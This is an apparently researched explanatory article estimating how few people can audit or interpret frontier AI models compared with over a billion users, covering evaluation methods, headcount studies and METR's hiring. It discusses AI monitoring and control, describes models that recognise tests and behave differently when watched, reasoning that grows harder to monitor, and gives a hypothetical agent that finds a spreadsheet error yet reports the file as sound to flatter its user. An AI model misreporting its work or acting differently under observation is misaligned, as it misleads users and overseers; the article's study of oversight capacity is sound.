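# How many people can audit or interpret frontier AI systems, compared with those who use them

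## What auditing and interpreting a model involve, and how many people use one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term covers the newest models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as well as unreleased models that companies have built and use internally. More than a billion people use AI chatbots, while the number who can examine a frontier model in depth is in the hundreds or low thousands, depending on who is counted. Most users don't want to inspect the model themselves, just as most bank customers don't want to inspect the bank's books. They rely on others to do it, and the profession that might do it for AI is small and new.

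### What happens inside a model

The model behind a chat window is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. Numbers called weights determine what those operations do, and anyone who has the weights can run and inspect the model. To set the weights, a training program shows the network a great deal of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is poor. Later rounds of training reward answers that human raters or other programs score highly.

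When a user sends a question, software splits the text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and converts them into numbers. The network transforms these numbers layer by layer. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next. After the last layer, the network produces a score for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. The user sees only this answer, which is the output.

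Engineers don't write a model's weights by hand, so they can't simply look up why it gave a certain answer. Developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits. One of its examples is a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers had all the network's weights but worked out how it did this only afterwards.

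Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for the "mechanistic" branch of the field, which is to understand how a network makes decisions well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it more precisely. In 2025 they wrote that the field still had a long way to go.

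### Four kinds of examiner

An audit is an outside examination of a model or its developer to check claims about safety or behaviour. An evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do, is one part of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous checks of a company's models and practices by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments don't meet that definition because they rely on public information and products that anyone can use.

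Audits also differ in what they examine. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, a statement of purpose by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and dangerous abilities, lists five types: evaluations of the AI system itself, and audits of training design, deployment, security and governance. Day-to-day work is divided a little differently, by what the examiner looks at. Suppose, for example, that users of a chatbot complain that it praises whatever they show it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

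A behavioural tester would try to measure the flattery from outside the model. The tester might write 300 short business plans, half sound and half with a fatal flaw, and send each to the model twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model gives the same plan higher marks when the user claims to have written it, the difference measures the flattery. The work requires experimental design, statistics and enough programming to send thousands of inputs and score the replies. Some questions also require subject knowledge, such as biology for testing whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

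Evaluators usually test models this way. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes them giving a model a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. The method has two well-known weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn anything from the results beyond the specific settings of the test. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, as it might in the flattery case if given 300 tidy business plans in a row. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

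An interpreter would run the same pairs of plans but record the activations, looking for a pattern that appears when the praise is undeserved. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from activations whether some concept is present. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations and need carefully chosen data. A probe for flattery may instead detect warm wording, which also appears in deserved praise. So the interpreter would then suppress the pattern while the model runs and check whether the false praise disappears and the honest praise remains.

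That procedure begins with a human concept and searches the network for it. In reverse engineering, the researcher instead breaks the network into simpler parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests it, starting again if it fails. Researchers have not settled how best to divide a network into parts. Both approaches require linear algebra, experience running large models across many chips, and a habit of distrusting one's own neat explanations.

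Frontier models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. A third examiner reads transcripts, which record an agent's actions during a run and often its written reasoning. For example, if a user asks an agent to check the spreadsheet behind a loan application, the transcript might show that the agent found a formula that counts one month's revenue twice, noted in its reasoning how confident the user seemed, and then said in its closing message that the spreadsheet was in good order. Someone who read only the closing message would miss the flattery. The examiner needs to know enough about software and spreadsheets to tell whether an error is real, and needs a way to find the revealing transcripts among many thousands. The written reasoning also calls for caution, because it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

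The fourth examiner checks the company's safety practices and may never touch the model. They ask whether anyone tested for flattery before release, what result would have delayed the launch, and who had the authority to delay it. They also ask whether the training rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which would favour pleasing answers over true ones. To find out, the examiner reads internal records, interviews staff and compares the findings with the company's published policy. The skills are close to those of a financial auditor or a factory inspector, plus enough knowledge of machine learning to notice when an engineer's answer is evasive.

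Brundage and colleagues consider this work essential because risk arises from the whole organisation, and a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", from lower levels where the auditor trusts much of what the company supplies to a highest level where the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet achievable, for technical and organisational reasons.

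Hardly anyone can do all four jobs well. A statistician who measures flattery well, for example, may not know how to find it in a model's activations. Any count of "people who can audit AI" therefore combines people who could not easily replace one another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an organisation without the full range of expertise should subcontract or join a consortium.

### Skill, access and the freedom to report

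Auditing a model takes access as well as skill. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Anyone with enough computing power can have white-box access to an open-weight model, since its weights can be downloaded, but the developer of a closed model decides who gets it. Auditors also need some information from outside the model. Brundage and colleagues list training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, and they want access to grow with the scope of the audit and the level of assurance it aims for.

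Short deadlines limit evaluators' access as much as permissions do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release. According to NPR, which cites SecureBio's disclosure, SecureBio reduced the scope of the evaluation and ultimately received four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

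The last requirement is the freedom to report. Developers tend to grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. Evaluators can also face pressure that isn't written into a contract. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, though NPR notes that METR otherwise takes no payment from AI companies and keeps control of its methods. People inside a company feel the pressure more directly. Apollo Research warns that internal auditors may go easy on colleagues to avoid seeming to slow them down. Apollo is an external auditor and stands to benefit from the comparison, but its point is hard to dispute.

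People often meet only some of the three requirements. A doctoral student in interpretability may have the skill to find flattery in a network's activations and complete freedom to publish, but can apply the method only to open-weight models. An employee of a frontier company may have the skill and access to the weights, but need the employer's consent before telling anyone outside. An evaluator under contract has some access for some days and may publish within agreed limits. Fewer people can therefore use the skill on the strongest models than have it, and fewer still can also tell the public what they found.

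### How many people use the models

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These are the newest figures, from OpenAI's briefing to reporters on December 2, 2026. Three years earlier, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, according to OpenAI disclosures compiled by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

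Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached one billion users, the Associated Press reported in *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). This appears to be a monthly count, based on Google's summary for August, which the Polish broadcaster TVN24 cites in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*.

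The latest company figure for Meta AI, the assistant inside WhatsApp and Meta's other apps, is a year older. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that more than a billion people used it each month, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement* (2025). It is doubtful that they were using a frontier model, because a year later Zuckerberg described the newly launched Muse Wonder as Meta's first frontier model, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). By then, Meta's separate personal agent, Muse, had a little over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada, and about a quarter of account holders used it on any given day.

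Anthropic uses a different measure, customers, and disclosed about 40 million of them when it went public in November 2026, according to Mediasat. That figure doesn't separate consumers from businesses, and one business customer may represent thousands of employees. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that Claude's website had 111 million unique visitors in August, according to Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. A visitor is not necessarily a user, and the estimate leaves out people who use only the app.

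A chatbot's monthly user count is always at least as high as its weekly count, because someone who opens it once in June counts as a user for the month but for only one of its weeks. ChatGPT therefore reached a billion users twice in 2026, with OpenAI reporting a billion monthly users in June and more than a billion weekly users at the end of August. If ChatGPT has a billion weekly users and Gemini has a billion monthly users, ChatGPT has the larger regular audience.

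The figures add up to more than three billion, but that total is not a reliable count of people because it mixes weekly with monthly users and 2025 with 2026, and counts anyone who uses two services twice. The double counting may be modest. The analytics firm Apptopia estimates that more than 80 percent of users actively use just one chatbot and another 10 percent use two, Big Technology reports. It is harder to decide what counts as use. Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries with a model, has more than a billion monthly users, and some of them may not think of themselves as using a chatbot. The safest estimate relies on ChatGPT alone, which has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. At least about that many people use AI chatbots, allowing for those who hold more than one account.

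Developers who build products on top of the models form a middle group between these users and the auditors. More than 9 million of them build applications with Google's models every month, Pichai wrote in July 2026, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*, or roughly one for every hundred users of the Gemini app. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up* (2025) gave a larger figure of 13 million, but that covered all developers who had used Google's generative models, not just those who did so in a given month, so the difference does not point to a decline. Both figures leave out people who build only on other companies' models. At the top end of this market, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to the prospectus figures in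 Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

Developers know more than most users about how a model responds, because they send it thousands of inputs and have to deal with the failures. Many of them could run the business-plan test for flattery in an afternoon. But they have only black-box access to a closed model, however much they pay. A developer who sends those 300 plans to Gemini gets the marks back but can't see the activations, which stay on Google's computers.

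## Counting the people who can do it: the headcounts of 2025 and 2026

No professional register lists the people who can audit or interpret frontier models, and the companies that employ many of them don't publish team sizes. Volunteers and journalists made the available estimates by going through staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and lists of publications. Their figures range from about a hundred people to more than a thousand, mainly because they counted different things.

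### A list of 67 organisations

Stephen McAleese made the most detailed estimate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by listing organisations that work on technical AI safety and adding up estimates of how many people each one employs on it. The total was 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 67 active organisations. Technical safety is much broader than auditing and interpretability; it also includes training methods, defences against misuse and abstract theory about intelligent agents. McAleese estimated that non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, adds roughly another 500 FTEs.

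McAleese found organisations through Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, and then visited their websites, according to comments on the copy of the post on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement. The FTE figure for each organisation was "an intuitive guess", McAleese wrote, based on its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. A reader then noticed that the table listed Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese merged the rows into one with 30 FTEs, and the total fell from 620 to 604.

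McAleese also fitted a growth curve to the years from 2010 to 2025 and got 21 percent a year. That is probably too low, because the curve assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, which inflates the early headcounts and makes growth look slower. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as 30 FTEs in every year from 2010 on. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this work in total, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

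McAleese's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), gives another estimate of growth. It put the number of technical researchers at 277, and going from 277 to 604 in three years takes growth of about 30 percent a year. That rate is probably too high, because the later list is also more complete. If the field has grown by 21 to 30 percent a year since September 2025, the same method would give about 770 to 840 FTEs today.

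### Interpreters and evaluators

McAleese gave each organisation a single label. The ten labelled "interpretability" add up to 122 FTEs: 40 at Anthropic, 29 at the start-up Goodfire, 15 at the nonprofit Transluce, 12 in David Bau's university group, 8 at the research group Timaeus, and five or fewer at each of the other five. The three labelled "evals" add up to 100: 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research.

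These figures count people by their organisation's label, so they don't give the numbers of interpreters and evaluators. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are under interpretability, although McAleese says they belong to a few different safety teams. Google DeepMind's 30 are under "misc technical AI safety research", although McAleese gives its interpretability team as an example of the people counted. OpenAI's 15 are under "LLM safety". Palisade Research also tests models, but its six FTEs are under "AI security" and so are missing from the evaluator count.

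Correcting the labels would require knowing team sizes, and the best available clue to those is how many people sign a team's publications. Eight people signed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), in which Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems it could help solve directly. An author list can leave out colleagues, so eight is a rough guide to the team's size, but it suggests that one of the best-known interpretability teams in the world is small.

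Fewer still have access to closed frontier models. Of the 122 FTEs under interpretability, only Anthropic's 40 work for a company with a closed frontier model of its own. The other 82 have to study open-weight models unless a developer gives them access to a closed one.

The non-technical list is even less useful for counting auditors. It would probably include an examiner who checks a company's safety practices, but it also includes think tanks, campaign groups and grant-makers. The table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, but a researcher there thought that maybe a quarter of the institute's work was relevant to the governance of very powerful AI.

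### What the count leaves out

Most objections to McAleese's count were that it was too low. An academic who works on technical safety argued that it covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and leaves out many university researchers who do similar work without using the name. The critic suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at American university programmes in "responsible AI". The count also includes some people at safety organisations who don't work on safety, but the critic expected the omissions to outweigh this.

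McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a researcher who splits the week between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and working on alignment methods, which aim to make models behave as intended. The table does not count this researcher at all. Full-time equivalents are in principle the right unit for part-time work, but nobody outside a university department can see how its staff divide their weeks.

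The figures for the large companies also surprised readers. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese had estimated 30. McAleese had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and conceded that the numbers could be too low because the companies had grown so fast. They have kept growing. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to the stock-market filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so a 2025 headcount of any team there is now of little use as a current estimate.

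Another reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's revisions. McAleese's 2022 model put the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, while the 2025 model puts it at more than 100. If each new count includes people that earlier counts missed, the current count must be missing people too. On that assumption, the reader put the true figure for 2025 at 50 to 100 percent above the current count, or about 900 to 1,200.

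This argument is weaker than it looks. McAleese replied that the new list does include more organisations, but that the model had also changed. The old model started each organisation with one person and grew it steadily, while the new one gives it its current staff from the beginning. Some of the extra people in 2016 therefore come from the new assumption, and are not evidence of who is missing in 2025. The point about university researchers does not depend on this argument.

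### The company headcount of 2026, and the claim of fewer than 200

A newer count, published in March 2026, covers only companies. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading AI companies how many people they had working on safety, and they declined to give figures. Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* reports that Glass.ai found 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

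McAleese counted 85 FTEs at three of those companies and didn't list xAI. Different definitions can explain the fourfold difference, which is too large to come from six months of hiring. Glass.ai counted people who secure AI systems against attack and people who try to stop chatbots from feeding users' delusions. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Many of these people have never audited a model or looked at its activations.

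OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said the estimate of its staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety work is spread across its main teams. That may well be true, but the companies could settle the question by publishing their own numbers, which Mint reports they again declined to do.

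*The AI Doc*, a documentary that reached cinemas in March 2026, gives a much smaller number that many people will have heard. It puts the number of people focused on AI safety at fewer than 200, compared with more than 20,000 working on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across the board). Tom's Guide called the comparison startling in *I cover AI for a living* and repeated it that autumn in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

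As a count of people working on AI safety, "fewer than 200" is several years out of date. It resembles the estimates McAleese collected in 2022: about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021, and between 100 and 200 in 2022. McAleese's own range for 2022 was 99 to 558, so the claim could have been right then. By 2025 the organisations on McAleese's list had three times as many people, and by March 2026 Glass.ai found almost twice as many at four companies alone.

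The claim is easier to support if it refers to people who can examine a model in depth. The organisations labelled interpretability and evaluations had a total of 222 FTEs in 2025, including some who do other work. The figure of 20,000 is no more certain. The writer Benjamin Todd put the number of researchers making AI more capable at over 100,000 in 2022, while McAleese would have counted only those who advance the state of the art, a far smaller group.

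### Counting papers instead

A classification from July 2026 measures the field by its publications. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract and put 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, under AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3 percent of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent), and the 2026 count doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

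Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, while tests for dangerous capabilities account for only 55. Yet McAleese's table has almost as many people at evaluation organisations as at interpretability organisations. The counts probably differ because evaluators mostly publish reports on particular models, which don't go to conferences, while doctoral students in interpretability need conference papers to get jobs. There is a similar mismatch in AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against you. Redwood Research has about ten full-time-equivalent staff working on AI control, but the three conferences accepted only nine papers on it in eight years.

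A count of papers doesn't convert into a count of people. Suppose each of the 999 papers from 2026 had five authors. About 5,000 people would have worked on them if nobody had written more than one, but under 1,700 if each person had contributed to three. Many of those people might have spent only a few months of the year on safety. The classification also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much of the field's work appears. A paper on the inner workings of a small open-weight model doesn't show that its authors could audit a frontier model, or that they would be given the access to do so.

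The papers are better evidence of where the growth is happening. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the classifiers' list of dedicated safety groups. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers they could check had one. The list misses about 10 percent of affiliations by the makers' estimate, which is far too few to change the conclusion that most new safety papers come from people a count like McAleese's would leave out. McAleese had already written in the forum thread *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number* (2024) that academic safety work had probably grown faster than the dedicated organisations.

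How much research counts as safety depends heavily on the definition. A Georgetown University study described in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* counted topics such as bias and found about 30,000 safety papers worldwide over five years, around 2 percent of all AI research. The conference classification puts fairness in a separate category and has 66 safety papers for 2019 to 2021, or 0.6 percent of all accepted papers.

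### Who these people are

About 90 of McAleese's 604 FTEs, or 15 percent, work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. University groups have roughly 130. The rest are at nonprofits, start-ups, the UK government's institute and training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. If we replace McAleese's figures for the big companies with those from Glass.ai, the companies' share rises to about 42 percent. That figure is crude because it mixes definitions, but the companies' true share is probably well above 15 percent. This matters for auditing because employees can't be outside auditors of their own company.

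The counts are strongest for the United States and Britain and weakest for China. McAleese's technical list has one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. That probably reflects the limits of searching in English as well as the size of the Chinese field. Chinese AI research did put less emphasis on safety in the past. The Georgetown researchers classed 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 as safety research, compared with 1 percent of Chinese ones, but those figures are too old to describe the field now.

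Many of the people entering the field are early in their careers. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, several times McAleese's technical count of 604. MATS reports that 80 percent of its earlier participants went on to work in AI safety, but it is among the most prestigious programmes and others may do worse. Even if only half of the 2026 fellows stay, they would outnumber the people in McAleese's count.

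That doesn't mean the number of capable auditors is about to triple. The same review found a shortage of senior researchers who can work without supervision and train others, and these are the people organisations want. Jobs may be shifting toward such people too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents has grown, and that its hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment.

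Philanthropic money for the research comes largely from Open Philanthropy, a charity backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the safety papers. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8. Acknowledgments don't record the size of a grant, and most of the papers have no link to a dedicated safety funder. Still, a researcher who wants to examine AI companies without taking their money has few large donors to turn to, and a change of priorities at Open Philanthropy could affect a good part of the field.

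### Users per examiner

Dividing the number of users by these headcounts gives a ratio that is easy to quote and misuse. The ratios below assume a round one billion users.

| Who counts | People or FTEs | Users for each one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Technical safety, if McAleese missed half the field | 1,208 | 0.8 million |
| Technical and non-technical safety, 2025 | 1,100 | 0.9 million |
| Technical safety, 2025 | 604 | 1.7 million |
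| Safety staff at four companies, March 2026 | 373 | 2.7 million |
| Interpretability and evaluation organisations, 2025 | 222 | 4.5 million |
| Interpretability organisations, 2025 | 122 | 8.2 million |
| Evaluation organisations, 2025 | 100 | 10 million |
| Interpretability organisations without Anthropic, 2025 | 82 | 12.2 million |

The ratio varies by a factor of 15 depending on which people are counted, so anyone quoting it should say whom they include. The uncertainty about users matters less, because using ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users instead of a billion would raise every figure in the last column by only a fifth. For people who can examine a model in depth, the rows between 4 and 12 million users per person are closer to the right figure than the 1.7 million for technical safety as a whole, though they rely on labels that describe these people poorly and staff numbers that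 are more than a year old.

### Does the ratio matter?

A high ratio of users to auditors is less alarming than a high ratio of patients to dentists, because dentists treat one patient at a time. Everyone who uses the same version of a model is using the same weights, so if a test with 300 business plans shows that the model flatters people, the result is relevant to all of them. Nobody would have to repeat the test if ChatGPT gained another billion users. On this view, we should divide the number of examiners by the number of companies or models. McAleese's 604 FTEs come to about 150 for each of the four companies in Olson's column. That may sound like a lot, but few of the people counted have access to those companies' models.

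McAleese has also argued that a small field can solve a hard problem. When a reader said the numbers were tiny compared with the climate change workforce, McAleese pointed to the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000. These figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search. The reader answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. The genome comparison is also weak because the genome didn't change while people sequenced it, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months and an audit of the old model may not hold for the new one.

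Although users share the same model weights, the number of users still matters because it determines how often rare failures happen. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million would happen about once every ten weeks at a service with 100,000 conversations a week. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would happen about 1,200 times a week even if each user had only one conversation. A tester who tried 10,000 conversations would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Computers can run more tests, but somebody has to think of the situations to try, and more users bring more kinds of use. A model that is harmless as a recipe assistant may be dangerous to a person in a mental health crisis.

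Agents add to the work of auditing faster than users do. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and the company's monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. No team of people could read that many. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their own agents produce.

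Anthropic deals with this by having software do nearly all of the reading. One monitor blocked more than 21,000 decisions in the month, or about one in 47,000. Another flagged one or two transcripts per thousand for further review. About 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers, which a small team can handle. This is the best evidence that the number of examiners needn't grow as fast as the number of agents.

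But the people who read those 50 cases depend on the software to pick the right ones. To find out what it misses, someone has to check transcripts that it marked as harmless, which is slow when misconduct is rare. If one in 10,000 of these transcripts contained serious misconduct, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or well over two years of full-time work. AI can help with this reading too, but then someone has to check its work.

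The work is also shifting towards the rarest skill, working with activations. Anthropic's interpretability team is increasingly busy with forensic investigation, Lindsey's (2026) term in *Interpretability team priorities update* for finding out why a model did something it shouldn't have. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators could once reasonably look for this in its written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, transcripts will reveal less, and more investigations will need someone who can work with activations.

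Those are the same people who develop the methods. Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand neural networks completely, but over the past year it has moved much of its effort to work that could help within 6 to 18 months. That is a sensible response to a run of incidents, but in a field this small, time spent on past incidents leaves researchers less time to build the tools needed for future ones.

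## METR: an evaluator with money and too few recruits

METR, the best-known independent evaluator of frontier models, had about 35 employees in August 2026. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the nonprofit could raise enough money but couldn't find enough researchers, even though it advertised salaries of up to $503,000 a year, according to Business Standard. She would ideally like the team to be many times larger, according to a fuller Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

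Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before starting the group in 2022 as part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The group began to split off in 2023. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months over six years.

METR has grown much more slowly than the whole field, which grew by an estimated 21 to 30 percent a year. McAleese counted 31 FTEs at METR in September 2025, so a staff of 35 the following August means growth of about 13 percent. Hiring may have picked up since then. CNBC (2026) reported that METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, and in late November METR listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its website, besides its leadership and policy team.

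### Pay and funding

METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. Its contributions for the whole of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. A commitment may cover several years of payments, so METR's income may not have grown tenfold, as the annualized figures suggest. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share of a joint grant from the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors, at about $17 million. That is more than all the contributions in its filing for that year, so at least part of the grant must have counted towards other years.

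Even so, $71 million is a lot for an organisation this small. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, including benefits, office space and computing, the money would pay for 35 people for about four years, or 70 people for about two.

METR has also raised its pay. An early job posting, probably from late 2023, listed a salary of $158,000 to $276,000. METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, posted in December 2025, listed $250,000 to $450,000, with a $21,000 bonus for referring a successful candidate. By summer 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* listed $286,000 to $503,000 for running evaluations. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* listed up to $579,000, more than the widely reported maximum. These are different jobs, so the figures don't give an exact rate of increase, but the top salary for research work rose by roughly 80 percent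 in under three years.

METR's base salaries are now competitive with those at the top AI companies, according to its *Careers* page. But the companies also give their staff shares, which a nonprofit can't do. METR's president, Chris Painter, noted this difference to Business Insider and suggested that more company employees might accept it if clear regulation gave evaluators an established role. Employees can find it hard to give up their shares. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the race to build superintelligence, Coxon's shares were reportedly about two months from vesting, when an employee gets to keep them.

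Talent is therefore the limit, as Barnes claims, but only at the pay a nonprofit can offer. Some of the people METR needs work for the companies it examines.

### When access was the bigger obstacle

In a 2024 online discussion about whether Anthropic could do more with outside evaluators, a commenter writing on METR's behalf gave a different account of what was holding METR back. The commenter agreed that METR was short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations to every leading company at short notice, but thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. The commenter wrote that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more outside oversight but nobody could provide it.

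Much of the work the commenter had in mind would have taken little of METR's time, so a shortage of evaluators was a poor excuse for not doing it. A company could have asked METR to comment on its draft safety policy, go through a checklist of good testing practice with its staff, or send one employee to observe how the company worked.

METR has gained much more access since then. In the first half of 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). By August it had begun placing researchers inside companies, and it advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* to help investigate incidents there.

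Wider access takes more of researchers' time. A researcher can comment on a draft policy in a few days, but someone who spends two months inside a company can't work on other projects during that time. In a May 2026 statement quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* (2026), Barnes called METR and other independent groups "woefully under-resourced". METR was struggling to build tests fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments wanted. 金融界 reports that even religious groups had asked it for help. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that the shortage of people limited the questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally. Parikh would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people.

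The statements from 2024 and 2026 are compatible. METR was already short of people in 2024, and outside evaluators still lack access in 2026. SecureBio, for example, got four days to test Astra. But METR can now get access to more places than it has people to send, so it would benefit more from another researcher than from another invitation.

### Evaluators that need customers

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks money is still the problem. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" he asked in an interview with CNBC, arguing that evaluators need a viable business model. An auditor also has to be able to publish an unfavourable report without losing business.

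Barnes and Venkatasubramanian are talking about different organisations. METR is famous enough to fund itself through donations. A new evaluator without that reputation has to find donors or customers, and the customers with the most obvious need for an evaluation are the companies that build the models. Anthropic, for example, pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluators who work inside the company, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

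Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. It added more than 20 people in less than a year, while METR added about four in the year to August. Vals AI may have grown faster because it recruits from a larger pool. Many people have the programming skills and industry knowledge needed for its tests, but few have experience checking whether a model is trying to deceive its developer.

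Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce have probably all grown since McAleese's 2025 count, given the demand, but even a few more people would affect how much work they can take on. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo has committed a team of six to OpenAI for four months. That is almost a third of the 19 FTEs Apollo had in 2025, so providing equal teams to two other companies would have left it with one person.

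### Researchers who change employers

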